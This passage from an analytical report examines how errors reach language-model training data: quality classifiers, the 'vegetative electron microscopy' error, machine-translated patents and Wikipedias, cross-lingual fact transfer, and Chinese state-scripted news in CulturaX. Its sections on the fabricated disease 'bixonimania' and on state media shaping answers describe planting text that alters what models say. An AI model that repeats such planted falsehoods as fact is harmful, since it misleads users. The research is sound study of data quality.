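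Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much such scores depend on presentation. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC, a dataset from Nvidia. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by more. Depending on the classifier, rewriting raised between 5% and just over 7% of the pages from a score of 2 or lower to at least 3, the usual cut-off.

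Part of the rise may be justified, since a tidy article can be better training text than a cluttered web page. But some of it comes from the language model ratings that the classifier learned to imitate. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 documents using the same instructions, the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The experiment changed style and tried to hold facts constant. Nobody seems to have published the reverse test, which would keep the style and make the facts false, or to have run known spun papers through these classifiers.

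Newer pipelines vary the examples used to train their classifiers and add more scores. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DataComp-LM classifier with a second one, whose good examples were 190,000 texts written by a language model and 10,000 web pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, scores text for quality, education level, knowledge density and subject, but a classifier that sees only the page can't tell that a false deadline contains less knowledge than a true one.

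The Ling team also makes its own altered copies by rewriting some of the text it selects, for example as Wikipedia-style articles or as questions and answers. Rewriting might turn "profound neural organization" back into "deep neural network", because the rewriting model has learned the standard term. The model would have no similar cue to correct a plausible but false deadline, so the rewrite would probably repeat the error in better prose.

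None of these filters compares a statement with its source, and some evidence suggests that their scores don't track accuracy indirectly either. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favored pages resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit. The study scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from outlets they consider unreliable. The filter's scores did not track the outlets' factuality. The reliability ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish true stories, but a filter that measured truth even roughly should have scored the two groups differently.

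Removing every retracted paper from the training data would still leave about 84% of the spun papers that the screener had listed by early 2025. Models also seem to learn little about retractions in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, and each model wrongly classified the article as not retracted in over 80% of cases. In an earlier study, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers (sample size from *Dead Science Walking*, 2026). None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the concerns, and most of the scores were high (*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, The Scientist). The papers in these studies were not chosen for being spun, so the results show only that models tend to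 miss a journal's later warning.

### What stricter filtering costs

A builder could set the cut-offs higher, but honest writing can share surface features with altered copies. Cabanac and colleagues ran a detector for text written by GPT-2, an early language model, on 50 abstracts from respected mathematics journals. None scored 0.9 or more, the range that marks a text as almost certainly synthetic. After Google Translate had turned the same abstracts into Chinese and back, 20% scored in that range. So did 36% of a set of abstracts that they had translated into English from a Chinese journal, compared with 81% of the suspicious abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

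A filter with that cut-off would remove most of the suspicious abstracts, but also more than a third of the ordinary Chinese research. It would also miss some nonsense, such as a garbled passage about robot football that scored only 1.5%. The samples of 50 are small and the detector is old, but any filter that penalizes traces of translation is likely to have the same problem, because many scientists use translation software to publish in English.

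Tortured phrases themselves are a safer target. Retraction Watch notes that some authors defend them as regional or personal style, but *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) rejects the idea that they come from writing in a second language. Scientists learn the standard terms of their field from the papers they read, whatever their first language, and someone who cites papers on random forests has no reason to call them arbitrary timberlands.

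Even so, looser versions of the method easily flag legitimate text. Clausse and colleagues searched a social-science archive for abbreviations that did not match the words beside them, a common result of spinning. The software flagged 9,322 documents, and they had checked 5,048 of these by hand. Most were false alarms, and only five additional documents looked problematic. A typical false alarm was "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", where the abbreviation comes from the French name.

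Trained classifiers disadvantage specialist writing in another way. Penedo and colleagues aimed FineWeb-Edu's instructions at school-level knowledge so that highly technical pages would not dominate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that scores differed widely between subjects, with science among the highest, and warned that a strict cut-off could leave too little text to train models for low-scoring subjects. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* found that the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to student newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

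Filtering line by line can reduce these losses, because it can remove a bad line without discarding the whole document. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) trained classifiers to label each line as clean or as one of several kinds of low-quality text. They labeled about 80% of lines correctly, and the best of them let bad lines through more often than they rejected good ones, which the team preferred. Such a classifier could delete a line of casino links from a court notice and keep the rest, but nothing in the sentence "An appeal must be filed 30 days after the notice" would mark it as low-quality text.

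## "Vegetative electron microscopy", a scanning and translation error that models learned

Unlike tortured phrases, which come from software that swaps words on purpose, "vegetative electron microscopy" arose by accident. It has the most nearly complete documented trail from an altered copy to a model's output, although part of that trail is inferred. An electron microscope makes images with a beam of electrons, and a scanning electron microscope sweeps that beam across a surface. There is no vegetative kind, since "vegetative" describes plant growth or a bacterium that is growing rather than dormant as a spore.

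### Two accidents that produced the same phrase

In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its pages in two columns. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that, decades later, a digitizing program misread two of its papers by joining words across the columns. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* shows where this likely happened in one of them, from 1959. The left column mentions "the vegetative cell wall", and the right column describes an effect examined "by means of electron microscopy".

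The altered copy has all the original words, but some are in the wrong order. Deduplication would probably not match a badly misread copy with a correct one. If the program read across the gap between columns on every line, and each column was eight words wide, half of the five-word sequences would stay intact. The Jaccard similarity between the two copies would be 0.33, and with FineWeb's settings the chance of a match would be about 0.2%.

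The phrase next appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, which used it in English captions and abstracts, probably because two similar Farsi words were confused. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi* in this context) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot in Persian script. If an author mistyped the word, or a translator or translation program misread it, the English would come out as "vegetative".

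Readers commenting on Language Hat's *Vegetative Electron Microscopy* found good support for this explanation. Many of the papers put SEM, the abbreviation for scanning electron microscope, directly after the false term. One has "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)" followed by the model number of a Philips instrument. The intended word was evidently "scanning", and the error could have arisen without the garbled paper from 1959.

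Alexander Magazinov, one of the researchers who named tortured phrases, had initially suggested instead that a language model might have picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and put it into generated text, which a network of fraudsters then copied. This could explain some of the later papers, but those from 2017 are too early for it. The scanning and translation errors may also have reinforced each other. One Language Hat reader imagined an overworked translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds the bad scan and leaves the phrase in.

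By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, and it had become more frequent in the 2020s.

### What the publishers did

A Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym reported the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. It appeared in a paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, a Springer Nature journal. Another investigator matched the paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and irrelevant references as well as nonstandard phrases. As of February 2025, Retraction Watch knew of no other retraction of a paper containing the phrase.

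The publisher MDPI corrected a different paper by changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the Farsi explanation. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a 2024 paper. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but the material under the microscope was cellulose made by bacteria. Language Hat's readers found that the sentence containing the phrase summarized a 2011 study cited by the paper. That study had used ordinary scanning electron microscopy, so the 2024 paper introduced the error. Elsevier later issued a correction.

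One version of a paper can contain the error while another does not. A commenter at Retraction Watch pointed to a 2020 article with the phrase in the abstract on its web page, and another commenter found that the PDF did not have it. Whether a training set picked up the error from this article would depend on whether it was built from web pages or PDFs.

### What the models completed

Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the 1950s papers and checked whether the models continued them with the false term or with something sensible. The table also includes what developers have published about each model's size and training text.

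| Model | Released | Parameters | Known training text | Produced the false term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | Up to 340 million | Wikipedia and books | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Up to 1.5 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Up to 175 billion | Common Crawl, web pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |
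| GPT-4o | 2024 | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Not published | Not published in detail | Yes |

Snoswell and colleagues describe GPT-3's completions as consistent, but they don't give the number of snippets or the share that produced the term. For a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of chatting, they report that the 17 most likely completions all contained "vegetative electron microscopy", and that the term was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. If that ratio compares the term's total probability with that of its closest rival, the term had at most a 69% chance (2.2/3.2).

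### Whether Common Crawl was the route

Snoswell and colleagues concluded that models most likely first learned the phrase from Common Crawl, because the error appears with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on that archive. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that they could make this comparison only because OpenAI named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper. No comparable list of training sources is available for the later models.

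The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorize more of their training data, so GPT-2 could have trained on the phrase without memorizing it. BERT is an even weaker comparison because it was trained to fill in missing words, not to continue a text. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books and a larger set of pages linked from Reddit, any of which could have contained the phrase.

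Even if Common Crawl was the source, the comparison doesn't identify the page the phrase came from. The crawls OpenAI used ran from 2016 to 2019, so they could have included the bad scans, the first Iranian papers, or both. The snippets came from the 1950s papers, which points to the scans. But those snippets discuss vegetative cells, so a model whose training data contained the phrase only in an Iranian abstract might still give it a high probability there.

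Completion tests have a more general weakness. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that models can finish some passages word for word even after researchers have filtered those passages out of the training data. Many of these passages follow a pattern, such as a list of American presidents and their terms of office, which a model can continue without having memorized that particular list. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is not predictable in this way, so a model that prefers it has very probably trained on the phrase somewhere. But the phrase is only a few tokens long and does little to identify which document it came from.

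A firmer test would train two models that differ only in whether their data include the suspect pages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes such an experiment on other text. The researchers looked for training documents where a model with about one billion parameters, given the first 25 tokens, reproduced the next 25. They removed every verbatim occurrence of 1,000 such sequences from the data, trained a new model, and measured how many it could still complete. Doing the same for GPT-3 would require OpenAI's data and a lot of computing.

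A researcher could partly check this without searching Common Crawl's whole archive, which runs to millions of gigabytes. Common Crawl publishes an index of the web addresses it has captured, so the researcher could look up the pages that host the bad scans. Finding them would establish that the text was available to OpenAI, but not that it passed OpenAI's filters.

### Completing the phrase and claiming that it is real

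A model can complete the phrase without believing that the technique exists. To test for belief, a researcher would have to ask direct questions, such as "What is vegetative electron microscopy used for?" and "Is it a real method?" It would also help to ask which microscope suits a given sample and see whether the model brings up the false term unprompted. Snoswell and colleagues do not report asking such questions, so Freethink's headline claim that AI thinks the method is real goes further than the evidence.

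Another experiment did test whether chatbots would assert a falsehood. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* both report that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot went on to present it as real. This is stronger evidence that chatbots repeat a planted falsehood to users, but weaker evidence about training, since a chatbot that can search the web may have found the fake papers while answering.

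Nobody seems to have repeated the microscopy test on 2026 models, and the result would now be harder to interpret. Since early 2025, many pages have explained that the phrase is nonsense. Training on an article that warns against "vegetative electron microscopy" still makes "electron microscopy" more probable after "vegetative". The warnings could make a newer model more likely both to complete the phrase and to answer that no such technique exists.

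### Other digital fossils

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is almost impossible to remove. They think other examples very likely exist. The phrase persisted for about four years, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but that doesn't establish that it is permanent. For AI systems to reinforce the error, they would have to write the phrase into new pages that later models train on. The growing number of papers containing the phrase in the 2020s is compatible with that, but repeated mistranslation could produce the same rise.

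*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) documents a clearer case of models spreading their own patterns across the web. When asked to invent experts, models often produce the same groups of names. Claude models tend to pair Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen, while Gemini models tend to pair Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova. Vasquez and Chen have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors in hundreds of separately produced documents. Because this error starts in the model rather than in a damaged text, the study shows only the later half of the loop that Snoswell and colleagues describe. It does show that model output can spread a consistent error to many unconnected sites, where a crawler may collect it.

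Digitizing old papers can also create errors that are harder to spot than a column mix-up. Some newer scanning systems use vision-language models, which generate text from an image. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) tested several on historical documents from Uruguay (CER is the character error rate, the usual measure of scanning accuracy). Where a page was too damaged to read, most of them produced plausible words that were not there, even when instructed to mark such places as illegible. Different models invented different words for the same spot. But an archive usually publishes only one transcription, so every site that copies it will have the same invented words.

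### Why deleting the phrase also deletes the corrections

Dropping every training page that contains the phrase, the obvious remedy, would also remove the pages from which a model could learn that the technique does not exist. Snoswell and colleagues object that their own article would be lost. So would Retraction Watch's reports, the AI Incident Database entry that reprints the warning, and any correction notice that quotes the words it replaces.

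An exact filter would also miss some of the errors, such as "vegetative electron microscope" or a scan that hyphenates "microscopy" across two lines. A model could then train on the leftover errors without the warnings. If a developer loosened the filter to ignore punctuation, it would delete sound biology, such as a paper that reads "These cells were vegetative. Electron microscopy showed thick walls."

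Replacing "vegetative electron microscopy" with "scanning electron microscopy" fixes a research paper without deleting the page, as MDPI's correction shows. But the same replacement in Snoswell and colleagues' article would turn its warning about the nonsense phrase into a warning that scanning electron microscopy is nonsense.

A developer could avoid most of this by having a language model read each matching page and decide whether it uses the phrase or discusses it. This would cost little because there are so few pages to check. But someone would first have to notice the phrase, and nobody reported this one until 2022.

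## Machine-translated patents and official web pages

The "vegetative" error involved one phrase in about two dozen papers, but Google Patents translates whole documents by machine. It supplied more of the text in C4, a cleaned corpus built from Common Crawl's April 2019 release, than any other website.

### Patents in C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens and found that Google Patents had more than either Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. They also counted the Google Patents pages by issuing patent office.

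| Patent office | Language of the patents | Patents in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 70,489 |
| Canada, Australia, United Kingdom | English | 3,146 |
| Japan | Japanese | 4,554 |
| China | Chinese | 2,283 |
| South Korea | Korean | 1,554 |
| Germany, Taiwan, France, Mexico, Sweden | The local language | 1,197 |
| European Patent Office | English, French or German | 4,583 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Various | 2,154 |
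| 48 smaller offices | Various | 711 |

The eight offices from Japan to Sweden issued 9,588 of these 90,671 patents, or 10.6%. When a patent has no English text, Google Patents translates it automatically. Dodge and colleagues treat their figure of just over 10% as an upper bound, because many offices also accept translations from applicants. But the figure leaves out the last three rows, which must also include some translations. Counting every patent in those rows would raise the share to about 19%.

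Google had to scan some older patents from paper before translating them, and both steps are prone to errors. Scanning software misspells some words and misses others. If it misses a "not", the translator may turn what remains into a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Dodge and colleagues give an example of a German patent that went through both steps, but did not measure how often either step introduced errors.

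Small errors can matter a lot in a patent, because the wording of its claims determines what the owner can stop others from making. A claim to "a container comprising a lid and a valve" normally covers a container that also has a handle, but with "consisting of" in place of "comprising", it normally would not. A translator that rendered one term as the other would change the scope of the patent without leaving any sign in the English.

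C4 keeps a page only if a language detector gives it at least a 99% chance of being English. This rule removes the Japanese original and keeps the translation. Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the corpus can therefore include only the altered copy, unless the inventor also filed in an English-speaking country.

### The Virginia vaccine notice

In January 2021, the English version of the Virginia Department of Health's website said that the Covid-19 vaccine was not required. The Spanish version said "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". WRIC, a television station in Richmond, reported that the department used Google Translate to offer its site in more than 90 languages. KFF Health News covered the story the next day in *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'* (2021).

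The translation did not clearly reverse the message, because "required" can mean either "compulsory" or "needed". The department defended the Spanish on the ground that many readers would take it to mean "compulsory". But others could easily have concluded that they didn't need a vaccine that health officials were urging them to get. The department's page later said that the vaccine "no será obligatoria" (will not be mandatory) and added a recommendation to get it.

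The wrong sentence may never have reached a training corpus from that page. Medscape's *Lost in Translation* (2021) attributes it to a Google Translate widget on the page. Such widgets normally translate the text in the reader's browser after the reader picks a language. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, which here would have been in English. The Spanish sentence is more likely to have entered a crawl through news stories that quoted it as a mistake.

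Other translation plug-ins store each translation as a separate page with its own address, and crawlers do collect those pages. The makers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated text from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules that filter out pages made by common plug-ins remove most of what they collect in languages with little text online.

### How much of the web is translated

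Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a set of sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl releases from December 2017 to February 2020. Its makers had used an encoder to match sentences in different languages with nearly the same meaning. Thompson and colleagues then merged pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair links "hello" to the Spanish "hola" and another links "hello" to the Portuguese "olá", all three go into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages. Some of these sentences are originals, and people translated some of the others.

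The number of languages a sentence appears in is a clue to whether a person or a program translated it. A human translator must be paid for each extra language, while a program can add ten more for almost nothing. To test this, Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation, to score a million sentence pairs for each of eight language combinations, such as German to French. The average score was 74.5 for sentences that appeared in two languages, 72.7 for three or four, 70.4 for five to seven, and 68.3 for eight or more. Scores fell in all eight combinations, and the pattern held for both short and long sentences.

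This is good evidence that machines produced most of the many-language text, but text that appears in many languages isn't always machine-translated. Professional translators translate European Union law into 24 languages, so a filter that removed everything in eight or more languages would delete some of the most carefully translated official text on the web. The encoder used to build ccMatrix also rates machine translations as slightly closer to their sources than human translations, so ccMatrix probably contains too many machine translations.

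Machine translation makes up a much larger share of the text in small languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text in the collection appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation accounts for a large part of all web text in small languages.

Text on law and government makes up a small share of mass-translated material. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Law and government made up 7.2% of the sentences that appeared in two languages, but only 4.8% of those that appeared in eight or more. Conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1%, much of it from the low-quality articles that Thompson and colleagues linked to advertising. State media also translate in bulk, for different reasons. If the 4.8% share holds across all the languages,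 the groups of translations in eight or more languages still contain about 36 million sentences on law and government, though many may be commentary.

These crawls are more than six years old, and translation programs have improved a lot since then. But old translations stay online, so a new crawl picks up translations by many generations of software.

### Small-language Wikipedias

No issuer fixes Wikipedia's wording, so it is not authoritative in the way a law is. But model builders treat it as unusually good text and often repeat it several times in training, and filters such as CCNet favor pages that resemble it. Machine-translated Wikipedia articles can therefore get more weight than the same text would elsewhere.

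The Greenlandic edition is an extreme case, and Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed to close it on 12 September 2025. According to the decision, reposted from Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. Most articles were very short or unintelligible, often filled with nonsense by experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later by tools such as Google Translate. One administrator with academic training in the language had been deleting the nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* cites a 2025 MIT report that attributes much of the edition to non-speakers using translation tools.

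Closing the edition doesn't remove its text from earlier crawls or downloaded copies of Wikipedia. A model builder looking for Greenlandic text has few other sources, and probably nobody on the team who can read the language. If the builder also used that edition as the quality filter's example of good Greenlandic, the filter would give high scores to similar nonsense.

Larger Wikipedia editions have similar problems but more people to catch them. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* described the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate articles with chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. One draft about a French noble family cited a book page that does not mention them. Other translations contained swapped sources or new unsourced sentences, and an article on the 1879 French Senate election contained new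 paragraphs based on unrelated material. Older translation programs would rarely have added a paragraph, though they might have garbled a sentence.

Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who found several of these errors, checked the first few translations on a list to avoid picking only bad ones. This is a fair way to show that errors were easy to find, but the sample is too small to estimate the error rate across the more than 1,500 articles the association says it has published. Its founder acknowledged that errors occur and said translators must now also run each draft through a second language model to look for discrepancies. Wikipedia's editors decided to block any of these translators who makes a fifth verification error after four warnings in six months.

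Wikipedia's March 2026 rule against using text from language models in articles makes an exception for help with translation (InternetUA, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*, 2026).

### Models trained on translations by design

Some researchers use machine translation on purpose to make up for the lack of text in languages other than English, and it can work well. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of English into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. The English came from FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value. They split each document into sentences, translated them one at a time and put them back in order. The translations and the original English came to 1.7 trillion tokens,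 on which they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The model averaged 43.8% on tests of understanding and reasoning in the nine languages. Gemma, a Google model twice as large, got the same score, while Qwen2.5 got 42.3% after training on more than ten times as much text. The gains were largest in the languages with the least other text. The new model scored 44.4% in Swahili, compared with Gemma's 40.2%, and 38.7% in Welsh, compared with Gemma's 32.3%.

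The model did worse on other tests. Wang and colleagues then continued training it on a mixture that was about half ordinary web text in the ten languages. The ordinary text was less than 3% of all the tokens the model had seen, but it changed some scores substantially.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Translations and English only | After adding ordinary web text | Llama 3.2, similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
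| Understanding and reasoning, nine languages | 43.8 | 44.8 | 40.4 |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Reasoning about Indonesian culture | 48.8 | 57.6 | 52.5 |
| Exam questions in nine languages, including English | 25.7 | 26.5 | 28.0 |

The model trained on translations did worse at French than every other model in the comparison, including some trained on far less French. On two-choice questions about Indonesian culture, it did no better than guessing. American educational pages contain little about life in Jakarta, so even a perfect translation of them would not have helped much on those questions.

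The last row matters most for official texts, because exam questions test specific knowledge. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so this model had learned almost nothing that the test could detect. A final round of training that included multiple-choice questions raised the score to 32.3%. None of the tests measured whether the model repeated the translator's mistakes.

These results do not contradict those of Thompson and colleagues, who measured the quality of translations on the web but did not train a model on them. The source texts also differ. Wang and colleagues translated pages that a classifier had picked for educational value, while much of the mass translation on the web starts from low-quality articles.

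A better translator explains less of the difference than one might expect. Wang and colleagues chose a fairly small program, NLLB-200-1.3B, to test how much noise their method could tolerate. When they compared it with a larger language model that translated longer passages, using English, French, German and Spanish, the resulting models averaged 46.7% and 47.2% respectively. Still, every sentence came from one reasonably modern program, while the translations on the web come from every program used since free online translation began in 1997.

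Wang and colleagues knew which documents were translations, so they could see what was missing and add ordinary text to make up for it. Someone who trains on a web crawl usually can't do this, because few pages are marked as translations. But the translations were not labeled in their model's training text, which was a random series of documents in different languages with only a marker at the end of each. The gains therefore did not depend on giving the model such labels.

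### Whether facts pass between languages

Most machine translations on the web are in languages other than English. The effect of a false Spanish or Arabic notice on a model's English answers depends on how well the model transfers facts between languages. Two experiments from September 2026 suggest that models do this badly.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many documents in each language that expressed each fact in different words, and mixed these into the training text of bilingual models. A fact might appear 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and any of the same numbers of times in the other. The researchers then asked multiple-choice questions about every fact and fitted the equation

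accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents that stated the fact in languages A and B. The coefficient β_A is the gain from one more document in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more in the other language. The ratio β_B/β_A therefore gives the value of a foreign document as a share of a native one.

In models with 360 million parameters, this ratio, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 0.9%, a model needs about 110 documents in the other language to gain as much as it would from one in the language of the question. The ratio was 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters, which would still need about 17 documents to gain as much.

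To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens, so the word "notice" in one copy had no built-in connection to "notice" in the other. The ratio was about zero, even with 7 billion parameters. When they made each pair of matching tokens share half of its internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop facts from passing between the copies, even when grammar and culture are the same. Replacing Arabic words one by one with English equivalents before training raised the English–Arabic ratio to 12.6%. Spanish shares an alphabet and many word fragments with English, so facts may pass between those two languages more easily than they did in these experiments.

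Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied how facts transfer between languages by removing real facts from the training data. They deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, then further trained a model already trained on English on the remaining Persian text. If the model could still answer a question about one of these facts in Persian, it had probably carried the fact over from English. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible, such as other large cities in the same country.

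Of the facts that the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 59.7% when trained on the full Persian text. The original English model, with no Persian training, got 27.5%, so the real transfer was about 12 points. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no clear difference to accuracy in Persian, which rules out the explanation that the model had simply seen less Persian.

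Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned a subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions barely transferred, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46% to 51%. A town's appeal deadline is among the rarely mentioned subjects. Oji and colleagues used a model with only 572 million parameters and one pair of languages with different scripts, so a large commercial model may do better.

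Neither experiment tested a true version in one language against a false version in the other, which is what a mistranslated notice creates. But if facts rarely pass between languages, a false Arabic notice should have little effect on answers in English, and the correct English notice should do little to correct answers in Arabic.

Translating the training text avoids this barrier by stating each fact in the language of the question, which may be part of why Wang and colleagues found that it helped most in Swahili and Welsh. It also puts the translator's errors into that language. The Japanese patents in C4 are already in English, so a model can repeat their errors to someone who asks in English without having to transfer them between languages.

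## State texts republished in bulk: Chinese scripted news and the Pravda network

Some states get the same text published thousands of times, whereas a mistranslated patent may have only one copy on the web. Chinese newspapers print articles scripted by the government, mostly in the original wording. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes Russian state material, largely by machine translation. A state script is authoritative in the sense that its issuer fixes the wording, whether or not its content is true.

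### Scripted news in a training corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for text from two collections of articles in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. CulturaX contains 189.5 million Chinese documents. The first collection was 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news.

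As their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains, they cut each document into five-word sequences and compared documents by cosine similarity. If each different sequence counts once, the formula is

cos = m / √(a × b)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *m* is the number they share. Waight and colleagues counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two equally long documents reach 0.2 if they share a fifth of their sequences. A web page that contains a whole article also reaches it, provided the page is no more than 25 times as long as the article (1/√25 = 0.2). Such a low threshold makes sense for web pages, which often combine several articles with menus and advertisements. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, and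 the other 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was close to this average for documents that mentioned soccer or the weather, but ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. It was highest for documents that mentioned plenums (full meetings) of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but most of these overlaps are too small for deduplication to catch. Two equally long documents that share a fifth of their sequences have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.11, so FineWeb's deduplication settings would almost never match them.

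Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading novels. Most of the matched documents repeat only sections of a scripted article, often alongside unrelated material.

The repeated sections are mostly faithful copies, and the search would have missed most heavily altered ones because it relied on shared wording. The Chinese case is therefore evidence about the effect of volume rather than distortion.

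### How the comparison with Wikipedia works

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers for the political science website Good Authority, reports that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. This is the most widely quoted result, but the two shares are measured differently. The 1.64% for state-coordinated text includes every page, on any site, that shares enough text with a state article. The 0.04% for Wikipedia includes only pages on Wikipedia's own site, not the many copies elsewhere.

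For comparison, Waight and colleagues also matched the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles against CulturaX, using the same threshold as for state text, and 0.13% of the corpus matched. By this measure, state text is about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text. The ratio in a finished training set may be smaller, because model builders often repeat Wikipedia several times.

### What commercial models memorized

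Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They picked 1,000 common 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorized if turning it into the real ending meant editing fewer than 40% of the characters. Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as for the other phrases.

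Many of the state phrases are strings of party slogans, which a model could have learned from any page that uses official language. Waight and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on a single day. They chose three consecutive sentences at random from each article and gave the models the first half. They counted 50 successes across the five models, 26 of them by Claude Opus, a success rate of about 0.4% for that model.

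Some of these passages, such as Xi Jinping's messages of condolence after disasters, also follow a formula. Others contain details that can't be predicted from a formula. GPT-4 continued a report on China's interest-rate cut of May 2015 with the correct new rates, 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. But it called the cut the third since 2015, while the article had called it the second that year, which shows that a continuation can pass this test and still get a fact wrong.

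### Whether more state text changes the answers

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese. Each time, they used up to 64,000 documents of a single kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked the original and retrained models 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government.

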